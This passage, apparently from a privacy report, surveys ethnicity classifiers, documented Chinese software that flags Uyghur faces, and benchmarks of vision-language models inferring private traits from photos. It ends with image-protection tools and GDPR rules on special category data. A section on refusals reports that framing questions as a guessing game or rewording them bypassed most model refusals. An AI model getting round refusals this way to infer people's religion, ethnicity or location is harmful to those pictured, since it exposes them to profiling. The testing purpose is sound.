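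Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on pictures from Twitter, news media and protests, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled by ethnicity. The classifier chose the same label as the workers for 93% of white people, 82% of Black people, 76% of East Asians, 74% of Middle Eastern people, 61% of Indians, 38% of Southeast Asians and 25% of Latinos. Random guessing among the seven groups would match 14% of the labels. These percentages measure agreement with the workers, which may differ from how often the classifier was right.

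Other researchers have since used the same labels. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), for example, used FairFace to test how well vision-language models recognise race, sex and age. A model scores well on such a test by reproducing the original workers' impressions.

### Four datasets with different ideas of race

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether classifiers trained on different datasets agree about the race of the same face, as they should if race were a plain physical fact. The test covered FairFace and three other datasets that researchers use to test for bias (BFW, RFW and LAOFIW). All four have categories for Black, white, Asian and South Asian people. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset and applied it to the other three.

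Every classifier was less accurate on the other datasets than on the one it was trained on. The one trained on BFW fell from 90% accuracy on its own dataset to an average of 72% on the other three, and the one trained on FairFace fell from 86% to 81%. The datasets therefore share many, but not all, of their rules for assigning race.

Khan and Fu also measured how far the four classifiers agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.78 for people labelled Black, 0.73 for Asians, 0.65 for South Asians and 0.62 for white people. The classifiers were most likely to agree that someone was white if the person was blond.

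To find out why, the researchers collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region.

| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes. They think the high score for Black people reflects a narrow idea of who counts as Black, which fits Gambians much better than Ethiopians. The samples are tiny, at 27 to 49 faces per group, and Khan and Fu advise comparing kappa scores with each other rather than giving much weight to a single one. The gap within each region is still large.

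Khan and Fu tested whether the classifiers disagreed only because each was trained on too few kinds of face. They split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with each other more than the four trained on whole datasets did, despite having far fewer training pictures. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the datasets' rules conflict. They are probably right, though thirds of one dataset also share a style of photography, which could explain some of the agreement.

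The disagreement also clustered on particular people. Some received conflicting labels in picture after picture, so more photographs would not settle how to label them, whereas the sexual orientation classifier's results improved when Wang and Kosinski averaged five pictures of each person.

### What to check before trusting an ethnicity classifier

An assessor should start by asking who assigned the labels. They may come from the people pictured, official records or annotators. A vendor that used annotators should be able to say how many judged each face, where they lived and how often they disagreed. Khan and Fu cite research showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others. The assessor should also ask what happened to the disputed pictures. If the vendor left them out of the test, as FairFace left them out of its collection, the published accuracy excludes the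 hardest cases.

The next check is whether the categories fit the people the cameras will photograph. Khan and Fu point out that the four usual categories have no obvious place for people from the Middle East and North Africa, for indigenous Americans or for anyone of mixed descent. A classifier limited to those four will still assign them one. A test on Han Chinese and Uyghurs alone doesn't measure how software classifies Kazakhs, who also live in Xinjiang. The best remedy is a trial on local volunteers who state their own ethnicity.

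Overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. The FairFace classifier matched human workers' labels on 87% of faces in news photographs, but on only 15% of Southeast Asian faces. An assessor needs a table showing how often the software labels each group correctly and which wrong labels it gives. If the software triggers an alarm for a single group, the most important number is how many people from each of the other groups set it off.

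### Software that flags Uyghur faces

China is the best-documented case of a government buying such software. According to IPVM, the authorities have sent a million or more Uyghurs to so-called re-education camps. Most of the evidence on the software comes from IPVM and *The New York Times*, and includes tenders, test reports, product descriptions and accounts of police practice. These kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

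**Tenders and standards** show what the authorities wanted. In November 2019 IPVM listed 12 government projects from the previous two years, all outside Xinjiang, that required software to recognise Uyghurs. Most buyers were police departments, but others included a court in Guangxi and an armed police unit in Qingdao. *The New York Times* had already counted almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions that sought the technology from 2018 onwards. One in Shaanxi wanted cameras that could "identify Uighur/non-Uighur attributes", according to the translation quoted in The Jakarta Post's *China using AI to identify Uighurs across China* (2019). The tenders on IPVM's list do not make clear who supplied the software, and a tender requirement does not prove that the installed system met it.

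The demand came partly from the central government. A 2017 draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes that face recognition should detect. The ministry never published the draft, but Healy found that a national standard published the same year called for "ethnicity" without naming any group. The draft required only 70% accuracy. In a city where one passer-by in 1,000 is Uyghur, software that classified 70% of each group correctly would wrongly flag more than 400 people for every Uyghur it identified.

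**Test reports** show that a function existed and ran. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a report dated January 2018 that IPVM found on Huawei's website. Huawei had tested Megvii's face recognition software on Huawei equipment. The report listed a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and marked it as passed, but did not mention where anyone had installed the software.

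Huawei deleted the document and replied that it concerned a test with no real-world application. It later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. That denial is hard to reconcile with a July 2018 patent application, described by Healy, in which Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences set out a system that classifies passers-by as Han or Uyghur. The application suggests development work, though it does not prove that a product exists. Megvii said that it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, and would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the IPVM report "purely slander".

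**Product descriptions** show what companies offered to customers. A programmers' guide on Alibaba Cloud's website listed whether a face was Uyghur among the attributes the company's software could detect. The function was part of a content moderation service, so it was probably meant for online pictures and videos, although Healy notes that it could also be used for surveillance. In December 2020, IPVM reported that Alibaba had admitted developing it.

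In 2019, Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, used its Chinese website to advertise a camera that recognised Uyghurs. IPVM reported that the company quickly covered this up. IPVM could not find another model from any Chinese maker that was openly advertised with the feature, and suspected that manufacturers were censoring themselves.

Dahua, the second-largest maker, had denied selling any "ethnicity-focused recognition function", but its documents from December 2019 and March 2020 described "real-time Uyghur warnings" in its policing software. Biometric Update headlined its report *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*, but the documents, as Healy describes them, show only that the software could send such warnings and don't record an occasion when it did. In 2022 the specifications of four Dahua cameras still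 listed race, skin colour and the facial attributes of people from the Xinjiang region, according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*.

A signed contract is stronger evidence than a tender or an advertisement. In December 2022, Chengmai County in Hainan awarded a $6 million contract for surveillance equipment. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reports that the contract included a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of the "Standard Configuration". The product could return "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur", according to The Register's *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*. Hikvision had said it removed such features in 2018. The contract makes that claim doubtful, though the wording could be left over from an older specification. The contract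 also does not show that anyone switched the function on.

### Evidence of use on people

The most direct evidence is from Sanmenxia, a city in central China. *The New York Times* found that police there ran a system that checked 500,000 times in one month of 2019 whether residents were Uyghurs. Best Practice AI, which reproduces part of the article, says police also used the technology to target Uyghurs in Hangzhou, Wenzhou and the province of Fujian. The 500,000 figure is the number of checks, so one resident who passed a camera every day would account for many of them. It does not show how many people the software flagged, how many of them were Uyghurs or what the police did next.

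Police can also single out Uyghurs without an ethnicity classifier. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group, as IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* points out, so once a camera has identified someone, the police can look up that person's ethnicity. Healy describes a Hikvision contract for Moyu County in Xinjiang that required face recognition cameras at the entrances of all 967 mosques, where identification would also reveal who went to pray.

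ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, was stopped at a shopping mall checkpoint in China in the summer of 2019. When she scanned her identity card and looked into the camera, an alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. She had learned to act like a wealthy student from the Han majority and pretend she had left her card behind, but this time she forgot to do so. If the guards could take her for Han from her face and manner, the danger to her lay in the card and the records linked to it, and a ban on ethnicity classifiers alone would not have protected her.

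### Procurement records published in 2026

In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group in Washington, Kondi (2026) examined 346,298 records of Chinese government purchases, some as recent as January 2026. She found that police in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong were acquiring AI-based biometric technology and that Hikvision remained a major manufacturer of the equipment, despite US sanctions. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that one of the terms in this material was "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm".

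That phrase suggests that officials still want to pick people out by ethnicity, but it doesn't specify whether the alarm responds to faces or identity records. According to Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, C4ADS searched for 165 terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any record that contained at least two. The search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed police as the buyer. A flagged contract therefore concerns digital surveillance in general and may not involve ethnicity classification. C4ADS cautions that the government may not publish its most sensitive contracts, so the counts probably understate the total.

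C4ADS (2026) found that data centres in the Uyghur region process biometric and behavioural data to target ethnic minorities. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* reported in December 2024 that Dahua, which Healy had called the largest supplier of surveillance in Xinjiang on record, had cancelled contracts there. The newer records make it likely that the surveillance continues, but the evidence from 2018 to 2022 is still more specific about classifying faces by ethnicity.

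### Why bias testing needs ethnicity labels

Ethnicity labels can also be used legitimately to test whether a system works equally well for everyone. Kärkkäinen and Joo used them to test software that guesses a person's sex. A classifier trained on LFWA+, an older collection of mostly white faces, was right for 95% of white men and 97% of Black men but only 43% of Black women. Its 77% average across all groups doesn't show this gap. The classifier trained on FairFace did worst on East Asian men but was still right for 87% of them.

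Such a comparison requires knowing, or guessing, the ethnicity of the people in the test. CelebA, a collection of 202,000 celebrity photographs, has labels for sex but none for race, so *FineFACE* (2024) could use it to check whether its classifiers treated men and women equally, but could not do the same for ethnic groups. A developer who wants to avoid ethnic discrimination therefore has to collect ethnicity data, which the GDPR restricts as special category data. That data also makes discrimination possible, and its labels could be used to train an ethnicity classifier.

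Each way of getting the ethnicity labels has a drawback. Asking volunteers to state their own ethnicity is the most respectful method, but recruiting enough people from small groups is slow. Annotators are quicker, but their labels have the inconsistencies that Khan and Fu measured. Running an ethnicity classifier over the test pictures takes the least effort but is probably the worst method, because it infers the ethnicity of people who never agreed to it and makes the most mistakes about some of the groups that most need testing.

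Some developers measure skin colour instead of ethnicity. Kärkkäinen and Joo object that lighting affects the measurement and that skin colour cannot distinguish East Asian from white people. Their objection matters less when a tester suspects that a camera works poorly on dark skin, because skin colour is then close to what the tester needs to know.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use racial categories at all. Khan and Fu cite one paper that recommends replacing them, because using them in fairness work may entrench them, and another that replies that people suffer because of the race others believe them to be. If the second view is right, a stranger's impression of someone's race can be a suitable label for a bias test, even though it is a poor record of that person's ethnicity. But broad categories can hide failures. Software that works for Gambians and fails for Ethiopians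 might pass a test that reports only on "Black" faces. Finer categories would expose the failure but would require collecting more sensitive data about smaller groups.

The risk is easier to justify if the developer uses the labels only for testing, as *FineFACE* did, stores them apart from names, reports only error rates for whole groups, and deletes them afterwards. The EU AI Act exempts some labelling of biometric datasets, but a developer who later uses the labels to sort customers is no longer testing for bias.

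Passing a bias test also does not make a system acceptable. If engineers improved a police alarm for Uyghur faces until it was equally accurate for every group, it would mistakenly flag fewer Han passers-by, but the police would also find more of the Uyghurs they were looking for.

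## Testing what AI models infer from the whole picture and whether image protection works

Training an ethnicity classifier takes thousands of labelled faces, but anyone can upload a holiday photograph to a vision-language model and ask what religion the people in it probably follow. Unless the model refuses, it can base its answer on clothes, objects and street signs as well as faces. The invented advertising firm could replace its trained classifier with such a model and a one-sentence instruction.

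### How small cues add up to a conclusion

The model converts the picture into lists of numbers like those it uses for words, then processes them together with the question. It has already learned from huge amounts of text and pictures to link a crest to a university and a style of candlestick to a festival, so it doesn't need separate training for each trait.

Suppose a woman posts a picture of her kitchen. She wears a small cross, a poster behind her advertises a Catholic parish choir, a street sign is visible through the window, and her flatmate sits beside her. If 5% of people in the town are practising Catholics, the odds that she is one start at 1 to 19. If such a cross is ten times as common among them as among everyone else, the odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. If such a poster is five times as common, they rise to 50 to 19, or 72%. In general,

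odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × …

where each r is how many times as common a cue is inside the group as outside it. A vision-language model need not work through this sum, but the sum explains how weak cues can support a strong conclusion.

It also shows how the conclusion can go wrong. Multiplying is correct only if the cues are independent within each group. If the people who wear crosses are mostly the same people who put up choir posters, the poster adds little. If the poster belongs to the flatmate, it is almost no evidence about the woman. The street sign instead helps someone find out who she is, because it shows where the kitchen is. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a hospital photograph showing a wristband, a room number and a distinctive treatment device. No single item identifies the patient, but together they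 may narrow the possibilities to a few people.

### The first systematic test

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, ran the first systematic test of such inferences. They took pictures posted on Reddit, such as photographs of kitchens and dormitory rooms, and labeled by hand what each revealed about the person who posted it, with the option of searching the web. They then read that person's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels for eight attributes, including sex, age, income and place of residence. More than 90% of the labels came from pictures that showed no part of the person.

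OpenAI's GPT-4V was the most accurate of the seven models, with 77.6% of its answers correct. CogAgent-VQA, the best model that anyone could download, reached 66.4%. GPT-4V did best on sex (94.5%) and place of residence (87%, including answers that got only the country right) and worst on income (46%). When no part of the person was visible, it was still right 76% of the time. In one example, it recognised a football team's logo on a dormitory wall and inferred that the occupant lived in Wisconsin.

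The researchers recorded a label only where they could reliably infer one themselves, so the test excluded pictures that reveal nothing. The 77.6% is how often the model matched those labels, and these figures don't apply to a random photograph.

The investigators spent about 40 hours labelling the pictures, or $1,400 of working time, while GPT-4V answered the same questions in five minutes for $12. At that price, asking one question about each of a million pictures would have cost about $22,000. Tömekçe and colleagues also let the model choose parts of a picture to enlarge, such as a letter too small to read on a fridge. This raised its accuracy in identifying a person's exact state or city of residence by 6.5 percentage points.

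### Linking several pictures of one person

A profile usually contains more than one picture, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, tested whether models can connect them. They invented 40 people and made a written profile and ten linked images for each, including portraits, medical reports and travel documents. In one task, the model has to find a patient's name on a medical report, find the vehicle licence in the same name and read the address on it. The wider benchmark covers 36 attributes and more than 50 models.

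The table gives results for the linking tasks, averaged over English and Chinese. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the first column of figures but not in the last.

| Model | Correct overall | Refused | Correct when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 4% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 45% | 91% |

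GPT-5 looks like the least capable model here, but most of the answers it gave were correct. The smallest Qwen3-VL model in the comparison, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored about the same as the one with 32 billion, so someone without a large data centre can make these inferences too.

The invented documents have names, faces and addresses in common, so much of the benchmark tests reading and matching. It is weaker evidence of what models can infer from holiday photos, where the clues are vaguer. The newest models tested date from 2025, and more capable ones have since appeared.

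Two other projects use collections closer to ordinary albums. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a dataset of annotated photographs for profiling a person from several pictures, along with a system that analyses details within each picture and connections between pictures. The system inferred private attributes more accurately than earlier methods. *PAL-Bench* (2026) gives a program dated albums with captions, any text in the pictures and a code for each face. The program must reconstruct 840 facts about the albums' owners, and the names and relationships of 653 people around them. It gets credit for a relationship only if it assigns that relationship to the right person. This rule would also be sensible for judging commercial systems, since they can make errors by recording correct facts in the wrong person's file.

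### Models and human judges on everyday videos

For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had published. Seven models and 60 human judges tried to infer seven attributes of each video's maker, including age, income and occupation. Both could answer "unknown".

The researchers call the models' abilities superhuman. GPT-4o mini had the best result for occupation, with 77% accuracy against 30% for the human judges, who chose from the same 22 occupations. But the 77% excludes the 96.5% of cases where the model answered "unknown", while the judges always chose an occupation. Across all cases, the model was right less than 3% of the time. Qwen-VL-Plus answered 92% of the time and was right in about 32% of all cases, roughly level with the judges, but it did much worse than they did on age.

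A company with millions of videos could still use the model's selective answers by keeping the few confident ones and discarding the rest, much as it might raise a face classifier's cut-off. An assessor should therefore ask a vendor how often its system gives no answer.

More material helped with only some attributes. When one Qwen model gave an answer on marital status, it was correct for 72% of videos, but for 61% when the researchers shuffled the frames. It judged age better from a video than from single frames. Single frames were slightly better for education and location, since one clear sign in a picture can be more informative than a minute of video.

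The models' explanations did not reliably show which cues they had used. Zhang and colleagues covered the objects that a model cited and asked it again. Mobile phones often appeared in the explanations, but their presence made the answers less accurate. Repeating this test is a better way to find out which cues matter than asking the model.

### Results for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation

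Most of these benchmarks leave out the traits that matter most here, often for ethical reasons.

| Study | Models tested | Religion | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tömekçe and colleagues | GPT-4V, Gemini Pro and five open models | not tested | left out deliberately | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | over 50, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 | part of a wider "social" category | not tested | not tested |
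| Zhang and colleagues (videos) | seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored religion separately. They had AI models invent more than 500 social media users, each with a religion and 11 other attributes, then write the users' posts and generate matching pictures. They then asked six models (GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen, GLM, Doubao and Grok) to infer the attributes, and used two judge models to score each answer from 0 to 100. Scores for religion ranged from 45 for GLM to 59 for Gemini, compared with 37 to 55 from text alone.

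The pictures raised the average score for sex from 19 to 93, but for religion only from 49 to 53, so the models inferred religion mostly from the text. On a subset of the profiles, 20 computer science students scored 30 for religion, and the four models compared with them scored between 42 and 55.

The setup probably made religion easier to infer than it is in real life. One AI model wrote posts to fit a religion and another guessed the religion from the posts, so both may have relied on the same stereotypes. Many believers post nothing that shows their faith. A benchmark of volunteers who state their religion would be more convincing, and it should also report the score for always guessing the most common religion.

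The evidence on ethnicity concerns whether a picture reveals it. Tsaprazlis and colleagues had 17 people judge 65 pictures, with two or three people judging each one. Their agreement was lowest, at 55% to 68%, for subjective attributes such as race or ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. AI models reported a clue to race or ethnicity about 25% less often than people did, although they over-reported most other attributes. A model that reports no ethnic clue may therefore have missed one or learned to avoid the subject.

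### Refusing to say who is gay, then drawing a "gay" face

None of these benchmarks measures how well a vision-language model can infer sexual orientation. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested whether a Google model and an OpenAI model would guess it from 150 artificial faces. Both models consistently refused to say whether each person was gay or straight. When shown two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, they refused 92% and 91% of the time.

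The researchers then asked the models to edit 1,002 artificial faces, making each one look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and either gay or straight. In a pilot, the models had added rainbow pins or a partner, so the researchers told them not to add symbols or extra people. Google's model complied almost every time. OpenAI's still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five attempts, depending on where the faces came from, and refused more often when the request contained the word "gay".

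Classifiers trained on the edited pictures could tell "gay" from "straight" versions 83% to 88% of the time. When the researchers split pictures made with the same instruction into two groups, the classifiers scored 50% to 53%, close to chance. Cropping the pictures to the face made little difference. Facial expression explained part of the effect, since accuracy fell to 72% among pictures with fairly neutral mouths. Hair contributed far more for women than for men.

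The 88% figure measures how well the classifier detects the image model's response to the word "gay", which reflects associations in the model's training data. The faces belong to nobody, so they have no sexual orientation to reveal. Each "gay" face also has a "straight" version made from the same original, so the only systematic difference between them is the instruction. The figure is therefore not evidence that sexual orientation shows in real faces, a question the dating-site studies left open.

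The stereotypes also appeared in text. When the models wrote character sketches from the edited pictures, without seeing the instruction, the "gay" versions more often worked in fashion or theatre and the "straight" ones more often played football. A company could get a similar profile of a real customer by asking a model to invent a character from the customer's photo, without asking about sexual orientation. The company might not know that the sketch reflects the model's stereotypes more than the customer.

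Datta and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked AI models for faces of people with and without a criminal record. At first their classifier told the OpenAI model's versions apart about 97% of the time, but that model had been adding police placards and mugshot backgrounds. After they revised the instruction to rule these out, accuracy ranged from about 71% to 87% across both models and two wordings. The faces were artificial, so the classifier could not have been detecting actual criminality.

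### What users fear and how they protect themselves

Li and colleagues surveyed 569 people, and 82.6% were very or somewhat concerned that others would use the information they share to infer private facts or make money. More than 80% thought platforms did too little to protect them.

In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, most of whom had used AI models. Fourteen mentioned the models' ability to work out locations, and one was shocked when a model named the street from a photograph of a pigeon. Eight feared that strangers could identify and harass them. Several blurred their pictures or chose carefully what to post, but doubted this would defeat advanced AI. The sample was small, and most participants were students.

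People are also bad at judging what a picture gives away. In the video study, the judges' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, and judges who watched the same video rarely agreed beyond chance. Afterwards, many asked for automatic blurring, warnings before posting and better control over who can see a video. Limiting the audience is probably the most useful of these, since it can keep a company from copying the picture, though it can't control copies that friends make.

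### Cropping, covering and blurring

Cropping a picture to the face removes the poster, the street sign and the companion, but leaves enough for a face template and therefore for identification. Cutting out the face leaves the surroundings, which can still reveal personal characteristics. GPT-4V scored 76% on pictures without people. A crop to the face also has to be tight, because the Danish study of politicians' photographs found that shirt collars at the edge of the frame had helped its classifier.

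A practical way to test a cropped picture is to ask several models what they can infer from it and which details they used, then remove those details and ask again until the answers are no better than guesses. Tömekçe and colleagues suggest automating this, with one model identifying the clues and another editing them out. The test can still miss some risks, as Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that leading models underestimate what combinations of harmless details can reveal. The tester should therefore also try the picture alongside others from the same profile, since a poster removed from one photograph may be visible in another. The tester should also check the file's date and location data, which can remain after the visible clues are removed.

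Covering or blurring details in a photo can stop a model from reading names, signs and documents. It is less effective against clues that depend on the general scene, such as an altar or a crowd at a parade. Even a heavily blurred image may contain usable information. In Leuner's dating-site experiment, a grid of 25 coloured patches still allowed better-than-chance guesses.

In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well a tool that automatically masks private areas of photographs protects the information in them. They asked three models 2,709 questions about 522 everyday photographs, covering eight attributes such as income, health and occupation. The models answered 77% to 94% of the questions about the original photographs and still answered 61% to 70% after masking.

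A test of such a tool should use pictures of volunteers whose traits are on record and compare how often the model answers correctly before and after protection. It should also include a version with irrelevant objects covered, because the results with phones in the video study suggest that removing a distracting object can sometimes improve a model's guess.

### Invisible changes to the picture

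Fan and colleagues also developed a shield that leaves the picture looking almost the same. It changes each colour value by at most 6 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A program searches for the changes that make the following sum as small as possible:

0.6 × P + 0.4 × U

P falls as the model becomes more likely to reply "unknown" to private questions. U falls as the model becomes less likely to reply that way to ordinary questions about the picture, so that features such as automatic tagging keep working. The program calculates whether to raise or lower each colour value, changes it slightly, and repeats this up to 1,200 times.

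The table shows the share of private questions that each model answered.

| Model | Original | Private areas masked | Picture encrypted | Picture shielded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP2 | 77% | 61% | 58% | 24% |
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 68% | 65% | 14% |
| Otter | 93% | 70% | 62% | 25% |

The models still answered 89% to 95% of the ordinary questions about shielded pictures. Occupation was among the hardest attributes to hide, perhaps because work clothes and tools are distinctive.

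However, a picture shielded against one model had little protection against the others, apart from a weak effect between BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs. Someone who posts a photograph cannot know which model a stranger will later use on it. The program also needs access to the inner workings of the model it defends against, and companies keep these secret for many leading models. All three models tested were older, open ones.

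The protection also weakened on private questions that the program had not used to make the shield. InstructBLIP answered 32% of these and Otter 36%. The benchmark counts answers without checking whether they are correct, so it can't show whether a model that replies "unknown" would guess correctly if pressed. A fair test would use models and questions that the shield's makers never saw, require a best guess and score it against the truth. It should also pass the picture through a social network first, because compression may damage the shield's fine changes. Religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation were not among the eight attributes tested, so the shield's effect on guesses about them is unknown.

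Earlier tools tried to block face recognition in a similar way. The best known is Fawkes, which Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020. It slightly alters photographs before a person posts them, so that the face templates made from them become more like someone else's. If a company copies these pictures and trains its software on them, the software should then fail to recognise the person in a new, unaltered photograph. Fawkes does not hide other clues in a picture, such as a pendant or a poster.

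Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues showed in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that newer recognition models defeat this kind of cloaking. A company can also obtain the tool and train its software to ignore the alterations. It can keep the copied pictures until a better model appears, while the person can't alter copies that others already hold. Uncloaked photographs posted by friends weaken the protection further. Testing a cloaking tool therefore means building a gallery from cloaked pictures and searching it with uncloaked ones, using recognition models released after the tool. The test has to be repeated when a new model comes out, because an earlier good result may no longer hold.

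### What refusals protect against

Model refusals stop some casual snooping without any effort from the person in the picture. Asked directly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the questions in the Reddit test and got 20.6% right. When Tömekçe and colleagues presented the task as a guessing game, refusals fell to 1.2% and accuracy rose to 76%.

That was an early model, but later ones are inconsistent too. GPT-5 refused 43% of the linking questions in English and 56% in Chinese. It refused about 30% on its low reasoning setting and 68% on its high one. OpenAI's image model sometimes refused an edit and then accepted the identical request. A refusal can also contain the answer, as in one reply that Datta and colleagues reproduce. It states that sexual orientation is impossible to determine from a photograph, then adds that "Image B exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community".

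A tester should ask each question several times and in every language the service supports. The tester should also ask indirectly, such as by requesting a character sketch or an edited picture, and check the refusals for hints. The share of questions refused (r) and the share of answers that are correct (a) should be reported separately. The share of all questions answered correctly is (1 − r) × a, which for GPT-4o in the linking test is 0.61 × 0.92, or 56%. If rewording the questions removes the refusals, this figure can rise towards 92% without any improvement in the model.

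Refusals also protect only against people who use a model that refuses. Qwen's image model, which anyone can download, carried out every edit that Datta and colleagues requested, and Qwen3-VL refused only 1% of the linking questions. A company can run such models on its own computers, where their developer cannot add refusals later.

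## Deciding whether a photograph is special category data under the GDPR

A company that runs an open model on its own computers still has to obey the GDPR in the EU. Article 9 tightly restricts special category data, so it matters whether a photograph falls into that class. An assessor has to ask first whether anyone can identify the person in the picture, and then whether somebody computes a face template to identify them uniquely. If nobody does, the assessor has to ask whether the processing still reveals a characteristic listed in Article 9.

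Whether a photograph is special category data depends on what someone does with it as well as on what it shows. The answer can differ between a school that prints a class picture in its yearbook and a company that sorts the same picture by ethnicity. The controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, has a duty to get the answer right.

### Whether anyone can identify the person

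The GDPR protects only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 4(1), a name, a location, an online identifier or a feature of someone's physical identity can make them identifiable, so the controller doesn't need to know the person's name. A sharp portrait almost always qualifies, because face recognition can pick its subject out of millions of people. A blurred portrait also qualifies if the controller stores it with a link to the person's profile.

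A photograph can be personal data even if it shows no one. A picture of an empty kitchen posted from someone's own account relates to the account holder, so cutting people out of a picture does not take it outside the GDPR. A picture of a crowd taken from a rooftop may fall outside if each face is a few pixels wide and nothing else singles anyone out. But under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, controllers have to consider every means of identification that they or others are reasonably likely to use, which could include comparing the crowd with sharper pictures of the same event.

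The answer can also depend on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors were personal data for the authority that had the key, but not necessarily for the consultancy that received them without it. A vendor that strips the names from its face templates can rely on this ruling only if the recipient has no realistic way of matching the templates to named photographs.

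The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so someone who keeps holiday pictures of friends on a phone can ignore the rest of the test.

### When a face template counts as biometric data

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The prohibition in Article 9(1) also depends on the controller's purpose, because it covers biometric data only if the controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

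Under Recital 51, photographs should not systematically count as special category data, because they meet the definition of biometric data only when someone processes them with technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. According to the ICO, a photograph is not automatically biometric data even if people use it for identification. For example, a receptionist who compares a visitor's face with the picture on a badge processes no biometric data, whereas a gate that computes a template from the face and compares it with a stored template does process biometric data.

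It is harder to decide whether a trait classifier processes special category data. Any face recognition templates it uses are usually biometric data because they could be used to match faces, but the classifier never looks for a match. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, discusses a similar case in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), in which a shop wants to vary its advertisements according to the age and sex of the customers on camera. Article 9 does not apply if the system only detects these features and creates no templates to identify people uniquely, as long as the shop processes no other special category data.

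The EDPB's answer changes if the shop wants to recognise a returning customer and continue the same advertisement. Its purpose is then unique identification from the start, even if it never learns the customer's name. In another of the EDPB's examples, a hotel's cameras alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to this, but the software also has to check every other guest's face, so the hotel needs their explicit consent too.

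Anyone assessing a classifier should therefore find out whether it ever compares one template with another. If a company uses templates to discover that a dating profile and a professional profile show the same woman, it is identifying her, even if it calls the product something else.

British guidance is less clear. The ICO considers that an organisation using biometric data to learn something about a person, or to treat them differently in any way, is likely to be processing the data for unique identification. On that view, a classifier of age or sex that uses templates could fall under Article 9 in the UK even though it identifies nobody. But Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the ICO's Draft Guidance on Biometric Data* describes a stricter condition, that biometric data get special protection only when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely. An organisation that claims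 a purpose other than unique identification should record its reasons and evidence in its impact assessment.

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the EU AI Act does, so a system that sorts people without recognising anyone can fall outside the GDPR's rule on biometric data. But Article 9 also covers data that reveal religion, ethnic origin or political opinions, and data concerning sexual orientation. A classifier that predicts any of these is covered even if it identifies nobody.

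### A partner's name, a website visit and an order for medicine

The CJEU developed the present meaning of "revealing" in cases that did not involve face recognition. In *OT* (C-184/20, August 2022), Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. Each declaration named the head's spouse, cohabitee or partner, and the Chief Ethics Commission published most of the contents online. OT, who ran such a body, did not file a declaration, and the commission found that he had broken the law.

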